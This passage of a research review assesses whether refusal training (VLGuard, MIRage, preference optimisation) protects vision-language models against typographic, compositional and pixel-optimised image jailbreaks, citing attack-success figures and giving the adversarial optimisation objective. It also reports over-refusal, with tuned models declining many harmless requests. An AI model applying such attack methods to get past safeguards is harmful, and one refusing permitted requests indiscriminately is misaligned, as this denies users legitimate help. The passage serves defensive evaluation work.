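FigStep has no harmless counterparts to its attacks, so it can't show whether VLGuard-tuned models refuse pictures of text indiscriminately. Weng and colleagues also ran their models on MM-Vet, a test of general visual ability that includes reading text in images. LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 30.6 out of 100 before VLGuard training and 30.7 afterwards. A model that refused every image containing words would probably have lost points. But MM-Vet asks ordinary questions about pictures, so a model could do well on it and still refuse every image that contains an instruction.

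Ren, Nakov and Naseem (2025) built a closer control in *DUAL-Bench*. They drew 1,200 harmful instructions as images, then replaced the harmful parts of each to make a harmless version with a similar structure. The typed prompt always asked the model to describe the image. Of the 18 models, 17 refused fewer than 2% of the harmless images, and Llama 4 Scout refused 12.7%. Refusal rates on the harmful images ranged from 2.8% for GPT-5 to 70.4% for GPT-4.1. A low rate on the harmful images isn't necessarily a failure, because the user asked only for a description. Indiscriminate refusal of drawn instructions therefore seems rare in models from large developers. None of the 18 had been tuned on VLGuard, so we don't know whether LLaVA would pass the same test after that training.

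### Changing how the text is drawn

FigStep also uses one clean style of lettering, whereas text in real images can be small, tilted or blurred. In *Reading Between the Pixels*, Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026) drew 1,000 adversarial prompts at twelve font sizes and tested them on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Mistral-Large-3 and Qwen3-VL-4B. At the smallest size, attack success ranged from 0.3% to 24% across the models. Success levelled off once the text was large enough to read easily. Mistral's rate, for example, stayed between 73% and 76% at every size from 10 to 28 pixels.

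Drawing the prompts as images did not always help the attacker. Typed prompts succeeded 36% of the time on GPT-4o, compared with at most 8% for images, and 47% on Claude, compared with at most 22%. The rates for Qwen3-VL were almost equal (49% and 48%). Some models already resist pictures of text better than typed text, so an attack success rate on the pictures is easier to interpret next to the rate for the same requests typed.

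Rotating the text by 30 degrees cut the attack success rate from 75% to 38% for Mistral and from 18% to 8% for Claude, but left it at 6% for GPT-4o. None of the rotations, blurs or contrast changes clearly increased attack success. GPT-4o's rate rose from 6.0% to 8.1% with a grey background, but this could easily be noise, since another measurement of the unaltered images gave 7.7%.

However, Zhou and colleagues found that moderate visual changes can weaken refusal while leaving text readable. Balakrishnan and colleagues did not measure reading and refusal separately, so poorer reading could have hidden weaker refusal in their experiment. A VLGuard-tuned model's attack success rate of zero on FigStep's clean lettering doesn't show that the model would refuse the same words in another style.

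### How much of the fall to zero is carry-over?

Without harmless images in FigStep's format, we can't separate better discrimination from a greater tendency to refuse. Long, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Jailbreak Defenses Work and Ensemble?*, tested LLaVA-1.5-7B on both harmful and harmless items from two other benchmarks, before and after supervised safety fine-tuning:

| Benchmark | Harmful items blocked | Harmless items answered |
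|---|---|---|
| MM-SafetyBench | 6% → 20% | 98% → 95% |
| MOSSBench | 14% → 50% | 97% → 88% |

If we count every unanswered harmless item as a refusal, the discrimination score rose from 4 to 15 percentage points on MM-SafetyBench and from 11 to 38 on MOSSBench. So most of the extra blocking came from better discrimination.

VLGuard training may lead to more refusals of harmless requests than Long and colleagues' fine-tuning did, because it seems to have a larger effect. Their fine-tuned model still failed to block 80% of the harmful MM-SafetyBench items, whereas VLGuard training cut LLaVA-1.5-7B's attack success rate on similar images to 0 in Weng and colleagues' tests. When Long and colleagues asked LLaVA-1.5-13B whether it would comply with each request, methods such as safety fine-tuning made it more likely to refuse both harmful and harmless requests, without necessarily widening the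 gap between them.

We therefore can't say how much of the fall from 90% to 0 on FigStep came from the model getting better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. It could be most of it, since FigStep's requests appear openly in large, clear text, or very little, since its fixed format is so easy to recognise. The harmful photographs may have contributed little even to that improvement. The model had already seen harmful text in the memes and advertisements, and random harmless pictures worked just as well in three of the four models that Wang, Guan and colleagues tested. VLGuard is good evidence that a small amount of refusal training can stop a plain typographic attack on LLaVA, but weak evidence that refusals learned from photographs carry over to text.

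## Does the model notice harm that arises only from a combination?

A FigStep image spells out the harmful request, so a model that can read it has the information it needs to refuse. In a compositional attack, the harm arises only when the image and text are combined. Barrios and Barrios (2026), in *What Does a Safety Label Measure?*, give a mild example from MSSBench. A user asks for the best camera settings for photographing moving trains and attaches a picture. If the picture was taken from above a rail yard, the model should just answer. If the user is standing on the track, the answer should include a warning. The question is the same in both cases, and neither picture is harmful in itself.

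### Why a combination differs from a new visual form

Changing the lettering of a typographic attack leaves the harmful words in place, so the model can still match them to requests it has learned to refuse. In the railway example, neither the photograph nor the question resembles anything a refusal dataset would normally contain. Every harmful example in Zong and colleagues' VLGuard dataset has a harmful image or a harmful request, so training on it never requires the model to combine the two.

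To see why this matters, imagine a model that gives the image a danger score $a(x)$ and the request a danger score $b(q)$, then refuses or warns when the sum passes a threshold. This could work well on VLGuard. Now take two pictures, a glass of wine and a bowl of peanuts, and two questions: "I'm about to drive home, can I have this?" and "I have a nut allergy, can I have this?" The wine is dangerous for the driver and the peanuts are dangerous for the person with the allergy. The other two combinations are fine. But

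$$[a(\text{wine}) + b(\text{driving})] + [a(\text{peanuts}) + b(\text{allergy})] = [a(\text{wine}) + b(\text{allergy})] + [a(\text{peanuts}) + b(\text{driving})]$$

The dangerous combinations on the left have the same total score as the harmless ones on the right. If both dangerous combinations pass the threshold, at least one harmless combination must pass it too. No choice of scores can prevent this, so the model has to work out what the picture means for this particular request.

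MSSBench is a little easier than that, because it changes the picture and keeps the question the same. A model that scores the picture and the question separately and adds the scores could do well on it if the unsafe pictures looked more alarming than the safe ones.

### VLGuard-tuned models on MSSBench

Ding and colleagues tested three VLGuard-tuned models on MSSBench. GPT-4o judged whether each response helped in a safe situation or gave a warning or refusal in an unsafe one. The discrimination score in the last column is in percentage points and again counts every error in a safe situation as a refusal or warning.

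| Model | Safe situations | Unsafe situations | Discrimination score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, original | 99.7% | 2.7% | 2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, mixed | 97.7% | 7.0% | 5 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, post-hoc | 95.3% | 10.0% | 5 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, original | 99.2% | 5.0% | 4 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, post-hoc | 64.4% | 62.1% | 26 |
| InternVL2.5-8B, original | 99.7% | 3.0% | 3 |
| InternVL2.5-8B, post-hoc | 63.3% | 60.3% | 24 |

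All the VLGuard-tuned models in the table had an attack success rate of 0% on FigStep, but LLaVA still responded unsafely in at least 90% of the unsafe situations. Ding and colleagues also rewrote VLGuard's refusals so that each first explained why the input was unsafe, but this raised LLaVA's accuracy in unsafe situations to only 11.7%. For LLaVA, resistance to typographic attacks is very weak evidence of resistance to compositional harm.

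Qwen2-VL and InternVL2.5 look much better in unsafe situations, but they also failed to help in more than a third of the safe ones.

### Is this just indiscriminate refusal?

Ding and colleagues think the two newer models became more likely to refuse any request that comes with an image, rather than learning to recognise harmful intent. Their main evidence is a control that paired the safe requests with a plain white image. Qwen2-VL refused 42% of these requests and InternVL2.5 refused 49%.

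But a model that ignored the content of the picture would have an expected discrimination score of zero, and these models scored 26 and 24. The reported percentages fit roughly 300 situations of each kind, so the sampling error is only about 8 points either way. The white-image control also supports a more mixed reading once we compare it with the unsafe scenes. The table below treats every response that GPT-4o did not accept as helpful as a refusal or warning:

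| Sent with the request | Qwen2-VL-7B | InternVL2.5-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No image | 20% | 29% |
| White image | 41% | 37% |
| Safe scene | 36% | 37% |
| Unsafe scene | 62% | 60% |

Adding a blank white image doubled Qwen2-VL's refusal rate, so wariness of images explains some of its refusals. InternVL2.5 was already too cautious without any image. But in both models, the refusal rate was more than 20 points higher with an unsafe scene than with a blank image, and indiscriminate refusal can't explain that difference.

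Some of InternVL2.5's over-refusal may come from its training mix. Ding and colleagues left out the 5,000 ordinary examples that had reduced LLaVA's over-refusal.

### Better discrimination or a lower threshold?

The discrimination score depends on how readily a model refuses as well as on how well it tells scenes apart. A model that answers almost everything will score near zero even if it can rank scenes by danger perfectly. Signal detection theory separates the two with a measure of sensitivity,

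$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F)$$

where $H$ is the share of unsafe scenes that get a refusal or warning, $F$ is the same share for safe scenes, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The formula assumes that the model's internal danger scores follow two normal distributions with equal spread, one for each kind of scene. If a model only lowers its threshold, $H$ and $F$ both rise and $d'$ stays the same.

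By this measure, VLGuard training brought no improvement. Qwen2-VL went from about 0.8 to 0.7, and InternVL2.5 from about 0.8 to 0.6. The starting values are very uncertain because the original models gave so few warnings, so a modest gain or loss is possible. The models' behaviour did become more discriminating, but the simplest explanation is that training made them act on differences between scenes they could already detect, rather than making them better at recognising danger.

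Barrios and Barrios found that untuned models often have this kind of unused information. They asked fourteen open models to label MSSBench scenes as safe or unsafe, and compared the probabilities of the two labels to get a risk score. Qwen3.5-2B gave the unsafe scene a higher score in 88% of 600 pairs, but labelled both scenes correctly in only 40%. It did even worse when answering normally, with no safety instruction. On 150 pairs, it flagged a risk in 55% of the unsafe scenes and 45% of the safe ones.

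A lower threshold doesn't always help. Ding and colleagues also tuned MiMo-VL-7B-RL, a model trained to reason before answering, on VLGuard examples with added reasoning. Its accuracy rose from 20% to 30% in unsafe situations but fell from 96% to 79% in safe ones, so its discrimination score dropped from 16 to 9.

### What else could separate the scenes?

MSSBench's discrimination scores are harder to trust because its unsafe pictures tend to be larger than its safe ones. The safe pictures come from COCO, a standard collection of photographs, and the unsafe ones come from the web. Barrios and Barrios showed that a rule based only on size, which labels every picture with a side longer than 640 pixels as unsafe, gets 82.3% of the labels right. The rule's discrimination score is 65, more than twice that of the VLGuard-tuned models.

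The models probably don't use picture size directly. When Barrios and Barrios padded all the pictures to the same dimensions, the two models that ranked scenes best did almost as well as before. But web pictures may differ from COCO photographs in style, and refusal training could have taught a model to refuse one style more readily than the other.

Barrios and Barrios therefore released a corrected set of 88 pairs, on which the size rule is right only half the time. Of the commercial models, Claude Opus 5.5 labelled 92% of these scenes correctly and GPT-6 Luna 66.5%. Neither paper tested a VLGuard-tuned model on the corrected set. Such a test would help show how much of the gain on MSSBench depends on where the pictures came from.

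Other benchmarks have different leaks. In HoliSafe, each pair uses one image with two different requests. Without seeing the image, the best of the fourteen models gave an unsafe case a higher risk score than a safe one 91% of the time. *EviSafe* (Li and Liu, 2026) takes a more direct approach, with 1,181 image-text scenarios and 2,452 variants that change the evidence that determines safety. A model that responds to the danger itself should change its answer when that evidence changes.

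### Training on pairs of pictures

Ding and colleagues argue that VLGuard's single images are too simple to teach a model to reason about harm. They propose MIRage, a training method based on their Multi-Image Safety (MIS) dataset. Each MIS example has two pictures and a request that links them. A language model wrote the requests, an image generator drew the objects, and GPT-4o and human reviewers filtered the results.

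MIRage uses about 4,000 of these examples plus 500 general ones. A larger vision-language model wrote the target answers, which describe both pictures, explain the danger and then give a safe response. GPT-4o also sorted the examples by their text. Those whose wording still showed dangerous intent went into the training set, and those with neutral wording went into the test set. In the test, the model therefore has to recognize the harm from the pictures, without the hints that the text gave it in training.

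On the MIS test set, MIRage almost eliminated successful attacks on InternVL2.5-8B. The attack success rate fell from 80% to 0.2% when the pictures contained openly harmful elements and from 85% to 0.2% when they did not. On 100 examples with real photographs, it fell from 76% to 0%. Nearly all the safe responses explained the danger instead of just refusing. For comparison, GPT-4o gave unsafe answers to 46% of the examples with openly harmful elements and 65% of those without.

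Prompting alone helped much less. Asking Qwen2-VL-7B to think step by step slightly increased its attack success rate, and asking it to assess safety first only reduced the rate from about 90% to 70%.

These results look less impressive because MIS has no harmless pairs of pictures, so a model that warned about every pair would get a perfect score. Ding and colleagues trained another version of InternVL2.5 on the same inputs, with the answers rewritten to begin with "I'm sorry". This version had an attack success rate of 0% on all three parts of the MIS test, but it responded appropriately in only 44% of MSSBench's safe situations.

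The training and test images also mostly come from the same generator. Still, training on single images carried over to some extent. After training on VLGuard with answers rewritten to include reasoning, Qwen2-VL's attack success rate on the harder MIS examples fell from 89.4% to 22.2%, compared with 1.8% after MIRage. The carry-over is therefore $67.2/87.6 \approx 0.77$, but without harmless pairs we can't tell how much of it is over-refusal.

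### From pairs of pictures to other styles

MIRage is one of the few cases in which researchers trained on compositional material and then tested several other styles. The results for InternVL2.5-8B were:

| Test | Original | VLGuard with reasoned answers | MIRage |
|---|---|---|---|
| FigStep, attack success | 38.8% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| MM-SafetyBench, attack success | 15.6% | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| JailbreakV, attack success | 18.6% | 3.7% | 3.2% |
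| SIUO, safe responses | 24.9% | 64.2% | 71.3% |
| MSSBench, discrimination score | 3 | 24 | 28 |

JailbreakV is a mixed set of 280 jailbreaks. SIUO has 167 cases in which a harmless picture and a harmless request combine into something unsafe.

FigStep differs most clearly in style from MIRage's training examples, which were not built around drawn text. Those examples still protected the model about as well as typographic training could have, with a carry-over of at least $38.2/38.8 \approx 0.98$. MM-SafetyBench is less independent, because Ding and colleagues used its harmful content, among other sources, to write the MIS requests. SIUO tests the same kind of harm as MIS but in a single picture, so it tests a change of format more than a change of style.

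It is hard to credit the pairs of pictures for these gains, because MIRage and VLGuard with reasoned answers have almost the same results on the first three tests. Both methods use target answers that explain the danger. On SIUO, MIRage's lead of 7 points is within sampling error. The pairs seem to matter more for Qwen2-VL, whose discrimination score on MSSBench was 27 after MIRage and about 15 after VLGuard with reasoned answers. But on MiniCPM-V 2.6, another open model, MIRage produced fewer safe responses on SIUO (38%, against 50%).

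MIRage's discrimination scores on MSSBench are also only slightly higher than plain VLGuard's, at 28 against 24 for InternVL2.5 and 27 against 26 for Qwen2-VL. But the balance of errors is very different. InternVL2.5 responded appropriately in 88% of safe situations and 40% of unsafe ones after MIRage, compared with 63% and 60% after plain VLGuard. Sensitivity, which allows for this difference in caution, is higher after MIRage, at about 0.9 against 0.6 for InternVL2.5 and 1.1 against 0.7 for Qwen2-VL. So MIRage probably helps models tell safe scenes from unsafe ones, even though they still give no warning in most of the unsafe ones.

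The MIRage model may do slightly better than these figures suggest. When asked how to improve a tennis grip and shown a picture of a young child on a court, it gave useful tips and added a note about protective gear. The judge marked the answer wrong because MSSBench treats any warning in a safe situation as an error.

MIRage also caused less over-refusal than VLGuard on MOSSBench, a set of 300 harmless requests designed to seem risky. The original InternVL2.5 refused 6% of them, the MIRage model 20% and the VLGuard-tuned model 87%.

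A smaller dataset that pairs each photograph with one harmless and one harmful request can also work. In *Compositional Unalignment*, Lee, Shu and Xiong (2026) raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's safe responses on SIUO from 26% to 70% with 1,400 such examples. The resulting model refused 7% of VLGuard's harmless requests.

### Do models miss the danger or fail to act on it?

A model might miss compositional harm because it overlooks something in the picture, or because it sees everything but doesn't infer that the combination is harmful. *VLSU* (Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that helps separate these explanations. It has 8,187 real photographs, each paired with a different text. Human annotators graded the photograph, the text and the combination separately as safe, borderline or unsafe. "Borderline" covers material that touches on a harmful subject without any harmful purpose,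 such as a history question about a violent event.

Seventeen released models then assigned grades from the same set of three. In a breakdown for five of them, accuracy was about 90% when the photograph, the text and the combination were all unsafe, but only 20% to 55% when two safe parts made an unsafe whole. Random guessing would get 33%, so the weakest models did worse than chance, perhaps because they tended to grade a combination of two safe parts as safe.

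In 34% of the errors on combinations, the model had graded both parts correctly. In the rest, it had misgraded at least one, so better perception or better judgement of single inputs would probably help too. Asking the models to assess each part and then the combination improved some weaker models but made almost no difference to Gemini 1.5 or Gemini 2.5.

Palaskar and colleagues mostly measured classification, and a model can recognize that a request is unsafe and still answer it. They also tested refusals in two models. When they told Gemini 1.5 to be helpful instead of harmless, its refusals of borderline requests fell from 62% to 10%, but its refusals of unsafe requests also fell, from 91% to 54%. The instruction made the model less cautious about both, much as VLGuard training increased caution about both.

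Xiao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models*, found in a pilot test that Qwen3-VL responded safely 98.3% of the time when the harm was in the text and 53.3% when it was in the picture. They then read 200 of the 8-billion-parameter model's unsafe answers, half from cases with a harmful picture and half from SIUO. In 37% of them, the model seemed not to notice the risky element. In the other 63%, it responded to that element without raising any concern. In one case it identified a firearm and then gave advice on swapping its parts.

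The larger Qwen3-VL-32B gave unsafe responses to 54% of the SIUO cases, compared with 47% for the 8B version. Xiao and colleagues reduced the 8B model's rate to 20% without retraining it, by adding a signal to its internal activations. They derived the signal by comparing harmful typed requests that the model refused with risky image-text requests that it answered. This is further evidence that models have some of the knowledge they need but fail to use it when the typed request looks innocent.

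Closed models have similar gaps. *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* reports that six leading models that refused typed requests did not reliably refuse visually encoded ones. Their developers haven't disclosed the training data, so we can't say which styles were unseen.

### Does training on combinations carry over to other combinations?

*Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm* (Saha, Suresh et al., 2026) tested this on a related task, classifying memes. Its benchmark, MuPHI, overlays harmless captions on harmless pictures to produce a harmful meaning. It also includes harmless versions with the same picture but a different caption, so a model can't succeed by recognising the picture.

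Saha and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on MuPHI's harmful and harmless labels. On a measure that averages performance on the two classes, the model scored 91.6 on new MuPHI examples but averaged only 59.6 across three other sets of memes. The researchers conclude that training on labels transfers poorly.

The drop of 32 points overstates the problem, because the other sets are harder or have noisier labels. Even models trained on those sets averaged only about 68 on their own test examples, and training on MuPHI came within about 8 points of that. Saha and colleagues gained another 2 to 3 points on average by also rewarding the model for explaining how the picture and caption combine, but this made results worse when they trained on a set of real memes known for inconsistent labels.

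## Does refusal training hold against images optimised pixel by pixel?

In the railway example, the model fails to draw the right conclusion from what the photograph plainly shows. A pixel-optimised image instead affects the model through its altered colour values. Refusal training could still help by making the model so reluctant to answer a harmful request that no small change to the image would overcome that reluctance. In practice it helps somewhat, but an attacker who has the tuned model's weights can undo much of the benefit.

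### An average and a maximum

Refusal fine-tuning lowers the average loss over a fixed list of $N$ examples:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell(\theta;\, x_i, q_i, y_i)$$

The attacker takes the finished weights $\theta$ as given and looks for the worst image near some starting image $x$:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \log p_\theta(h \mid x+\delta,\, q)$$

Here $h$ is a harmful answer to the request $q$, and the condition under the maximum limits the change in each colour value to at most $\epsilon$. A common choice of $\epsilon$ is 16/255, or 16 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

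Refusal training can bring the loss close to zero on every training example and still leave an image within $\epsilon$ of one of them that makes the model comply, because a low average loss on the examples doesn't limit the maximum loss near them. A larger training set would probably still leave out the worst image near each example.

The attacker also has many values to adjust. LLaVA-1.5's encoder takes images of 336 by 336 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which gives $336 \times 336 \times 3 = 338{,}688$ adjustable values, or more than 100 for each of VLGuard's roughly 3,000 training pairs. This is only a rough comparison, because the model also relies on what it learned before refusal training. But Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, found that a single image could jailbreak eight models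 at once, and that finding it took about as many optimisation steps as jailbreaking one model. They suggest that images give the attacker so much freedom that having to jailbreak eight models adds few constraints.

Adversarial training tries to close the gap by putting the attacker's maximum inside the training objective. In the notation of *Adversary-Aware DPO*, it solves

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\delta \in \Delta} \; \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)$$

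where $\Delta$ is the set of permitted changes. Ordinary refusal training has no inner maximum.

### Three tests with different meanings

To test whether a model tuned on VLGuard resists optimised images, a developer can compute the images on the original model and try them on the tuned one. The developer can also use images that someone computed on a different model, or run the optimisation again on the tuned model itself.

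The maximum above depends on the weights $\theta$, which tuning has changed, so only the fresh search measures worst-case resistance. Even if replayed or borrowed images fail, a fresh search might still find images that work.

Even a fresh search gives only a lower bound on the model's vulnerability, because it may miss the most effective image. A low attack success rate can therefore also mean that the search was poor.

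Weng and colleagues ranked VLGuard among the two most effective defences against each of four kinds of optimised image. The ranking helps in choosing between defences, but it is weak evidence about worst-case performance unless the images were optimised anew against each tuned model.

### Why old images stop working

Schaeffer and colleagues tested optimised images on more than 40 open vision-language models. An image always jailbroke the model it was optimised on, about as quickly whether or not the underlying language model had received safety training. It had little or no effect on other models, even those with the same image encoder or the same language model. Images optimised on a group of eight models jailbroke all eight but failed on every model outside the group.

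The researchers then tested whether attacks transfer between closely related models. Claude 3 Opus, a language model, scored how harmful and helpful the answers were. When an image was optimised on a model after one pass through its training data, that model's answers scored about 87.5%. With the same image, the model's answers after three passes scored only about 40%, compared with about 30% without an attack. The extra training therefore removed more than 80% of the attack's effect, although it used the same ordinary data and had nothing to do with safety.

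The main problem with replay tests is that replayed images may stop working after refusal training either because the model learned to refuse or simply because its weights changed. A fairer test would include a control model given the same amount of ordinary training without any refusals.

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, offer an explanation. Take a simple network that turns an input into an internal vector $\phi(x)$ and then computes an output $w \cdot \phi(x)$. A second network can compute exactly the same output for every input while using rotated internal vectors. Any change to the input then has the same effect on both networks. But if an attacker adds a change $\delta$ directly to the internal vector, the effect is $w \cdot \delta$ on the first network and $w \cdot (Q\delta)$ on the second, where $Q$ is the rotation. For a random rotation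 in $H$ dimensions, the second effect is as likely to help as to harm. If the attacker chose the best $\delta$ for the first network, the average size of the second effect relative to the first is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}$$

With $H = 4{,}096$, the width of the language model in LLaVA-1.5-7B, this is about 1.2%.

Gupta and colleagues argue that text is the language model's real input, and that an image acts as an internal change because the encoder and projection layer insert it as continuous vectors. Their experiments fit this account. Optimised text suffixes often transferred between models, but optimised images did so only when the models' representations after the projection layer were closely aligned. A tuned copy of a model is much closer to the original than a randomly rotated copy would be, which may be why images still partly transfer between related models.

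Developers shouldn't rely on this fragility, because *Simulated Ensemble Attack* reports that images prepared on an open base model can still jailbreak safety-tuned versions of that model.

### A fresh search on VLGuard-tuned models

Zong and colleagues ran such a test in an appendix. They computed images on the weights of LLaVA-1.5-7B and of its two VLGuard-tuned versions, with a limit of 16 steps per colour value. Detoxify, a classifier of toxic text, then scored the answers. The table gives the share of answers with any kind of toxicity:

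| Model | Ordinary image | Optimised image | Increase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 39.0% | 49.1% | 10.0 |
| VLGuard, mixed | 19.3% | 41.5% | 22.2 |
| VLGuard, post-hoc | 15.2% | 37.9% | 22.7 |

Both tuned models stayed safer than the original under attack, but the attack reduced their safety more than the original's. The post-hoc model's advantage over the original shrank from 24 points to 11, and the mixed model's from 20 points to 8. Under attack, the post-hoc model was about as toxic as the original was without an attack.

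The same two tuned versions had an attack success rate of 0% on FigStep, but the two tests measure different things. A toxicity classifier detects insults, threats and obscenity, so it could miss a polite and detailed answer about fraud. VLGuard trains a model to refuse requests, which may do little to stop it from writing offensive text.

The attack raised the original model's toxicity by only 10 points, so the search may have been fairly weak. A stronger search could raise the tuned models' rates further. Zong and colleagues expected a search with access to the weights to make the tuned models more harmful, and left defence against it to future work.

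They also tested an automated attack that rewrites typed requests without access to the model's weights. Its success rate fell from 62% on the original model to 34% on the post-hoc model and 20% on the mixed model. VLGuard therefore gave some protection against an attacker who adapts, and it reduced the success rate proportionally more for rewritten text than for optimised images.

### Refusal training and preference training compared

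*Adversary-Aware DPO* addresses the question more directly because it counts harmful answers to harmful requests. The study tuned two versions each of LLaVA-1.5-7B and LLaVA-1.6-7B, one with refusal fine-tuning and the other with direct preference optimisation, on 200 harmful image-text pairs and 500 ordinary examples. The harmful pairs included typographic and generated images but no pixel-optimised ones, so neither version had seen that style of attack during tuning.

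The study then used 200 requests from HarmBench in two attacks. In one, a single optimised image accompanied every request. In the other, each request had its own image. The HarmBench classifier gave these attack success rates, with a typographic test for comparison:

| Model and training | One shared image | Separate images | Typographic |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, original | 64.5% | 84.0% | 22.2% |
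| LLaVA-1.5, refusal fine-tuning | 19.0% | 76.0% | 0.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5, preference optimisation | 12.0% | 33.0% | 0.7% |
| LLaVA-1.6, original | 33.5% | 48.5% | 8.5% |
| LLaVA-1.6, refusal fine-tuning | 6.5% | 22.5% | 2.0% |
| LLaVA-1.6, preference optimisation | 2.0% | 7.0% | 1.2% |

Refusal fine-tuning nearly eliminated successful typographic attacks on LLaVA-1.5 but had little effect on attacks using images optimised pixel by pixel. The success rate of the pixel-optimised attacks fell from 84% to 76%, a drop hardly larger than the sampling error with 200 requests. A developer who tested only typographic images would have concluded that the model was safe.

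The study also trained versions on optimised images. The full adversarial method reduced success with separate images to 0.5% on LLaVA-1.5 and 0% on LLaVA-1.6. If we use these rates as the result of training on the style itself, the carry-over from refusal fine-tuning on LLaVA-1.5 is

$$\frac{84.0 - 76.0}{84.0 - 0.5} \approx 0.10$$

For preference optimisation it is 0.61. On LLaVA-1.6 the two figures are 0.54 and 0.86. These figures are approximate because the adversarial method changed the loss and the training schedule as well as the images.

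Preference optimisation may do better because its rejected answers lower the probability of harmful answers, which the attacker needs to raise. Longer training could also explain some of the difference, since on LLaVA-1.5 preference optimisation made ten passes through the data and refusal fine-tuning made two.

*Adversary-Aware DPO* calls both attacks white-box, which implies that the images were optimised separately against each tuned model. The 76% rate on LLaVA-1.5 also suggests this, since images reused from before further training tend to be less effective after it. If the images were reused, the true worst-case rates would probably be higher than those in the table.

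In a two-dimensional plot of LLaVA-1.5's internal states, harmful requests lay close together when there was no attack. Adding an optimised image moved them towards the harmless requests. Adversarial training reversed this shift, but refusal fine-tuning did not. Perhaps refusal fine-tuning makes the model better at refusing what it recognises as harmful, while the image interferes with that recognition. The plot can't establish this, because two dimensions leave out most of what the internal state contains.

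### Random noise

Random noise also changes pixels slightly, but it isn't optimised to attack a model. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models*, added Gaussian noise to images and paired them with 1,200 text prompts that tend to draw out toxic continuations. They counted an attack as successful if any of the scores the answer received from the Perspective API, another toxicity classifier, was above 0.5.

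| Model | Original, clean → noisy | VLGuard-tuned, clean → noisy |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-8B | 50.5% → 57.2% | 27.7% → 39.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 57.7% → 60.1% | 50.3% → 52.3% |
| MiniGPT-4-13B | 34.8% → 44.1% | 41.3% → 43.7% |

Noise erased about half of VLGuard-tuned InternVL2's safety gain, measured against the original model on clean images. The tuned model still had a gain of 17 points over the original model when both were given noisy images. Noise made little difference to the other two tuned models, but they had little protection to lose. MiniGPT-4 was more toxic on clean images after VLGuard training than before.

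In the LLaVA results, post-hoc training reduced toxicity on ordinary images only from 58% to 50%, which is hard to reconcile with the drop from 39% to 15% in Zong and colleagues' appendix. The studies used different classifiers, which may explain part of the disagreement, but the size of VLGuard's benefit on toxic text is uncertain even without an attack.

Noise is a much weaker test than an optimised image because its effects mostly cancel out. Suppose that a small change to colour value $i$ alters the model's tendency to comply at a rate $g_i$. The total effect of a set of small changes is then roughly $\sum_i g_i \delta_i$. If an attacker makes every change push towards compliance, the effects add up to

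$$\epsilon \sum_i |g_i|$$

If each value instead moves up or down by $\epsilon$ at random, some changes push towards compliance and others away from it. The typical total is only

$$\epsilon \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i g_i^2}$$

When all the $g_i$ have the same size, the first total is larger by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of colour values. For a 336 by 336 image, this is $\sqrt{338{,}688} \approx 582$. The actual factor will be different because real models aren't linear and the $g_i$ differ in size. Still, a model can easily withstand noise and fail against an optimised image.

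The experiments show the same difference between noise and optimised images. On the original MiniGPT-4, the attack success rate stopped rising as the noise got stronger, going from 46% at a standard deviation of 50/255 to 44% at 75/255. With optimised images, it kept rising as the limit on pixel changes increased, from 54% at 16/255 to 67% at 64/255.

On VLGuard-tuned LLaVA, noise raised the attack success rate by 2 points, while optimised images with pixel changes limited to 32/255 raised it by 20, to 70%. Wang, Zuo and colleagues also trained models, including InternVL2, on noisy images together with refusals. The trained InternVL2 had a success rate of 34.5% under noise and 70.6% with optimised images. If those images were computed on different weights, a new search on the trained model's own weights could succeed even more often. *UniGuard* (2024) tests a protective layer around the model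 instead of refusal training, and also reports a higher success rate for optimised images (25%) than for noise (12%).

### Newer models

Most of this evidence comes from LLaVA and other models released in 2023 or 2024. Wang, Zuo and colleagues also tested some later models on noisy images, without giving them further refusal training. Noise with a standard deviation of 70/255 raised the toxicity rate from 37% to 46% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 44% to 54% for InternVL2.5-8B, but only from 45% to 49% for Llama 3.2 Vision 11B.

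The closest evidence from 2026 is about accuracy rather than refusal. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) tested Qwen3-VL-8B, whose image encoder is very different from LLaVA's, on 300 photographs with optimised changes of up to 16/255. Accuracy fell to 29% on captioning and 38% on questions about the pictures. So the newer encoder is still easy to mislead, but a model that misreads a photograph won't necessarily answer a harmful request.

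No 2026 study seems to have repeated the fresh search on a refusal-tuned version of a current model. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, says that VLGuard and the later dataset for noise training improve resistance to noise and jailbreaks. That fairly describes the results on noise and FigStep, but it should not be extended to images optimised on the tuned weights.

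This kind of search needs the model's weights, so only a closed model's developers, or evaluators to whom they give access, can measure how it responds to images computed on its own weights. Outsiders have to rely on images computed on other models, and researchers are still working on making those transfer better, as in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026).

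## Can refusals taught with text alone protect against harmful images?

Text-only refusal training is the extreme case of an unseen style, since it includes no attack images of any kind. There is still some reason to expect protection, because the language model that learned to refuse processes both the typed request and the projected image. Such protection would be very convenient, as harmful requests are much easier to collect as text than as image-text pairs.

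The published results conflict. In one study, text-only safety data barely reduced FigStep's success rate. In others, text-only training nearly eliminated successful FigStep attacks.

### Unlearning harmful answers

The main evidence for carry-over comes from Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment*. They used unlearning, which trains a model away from harmful answers as well as towards refusals. In the text-only version, the loss is

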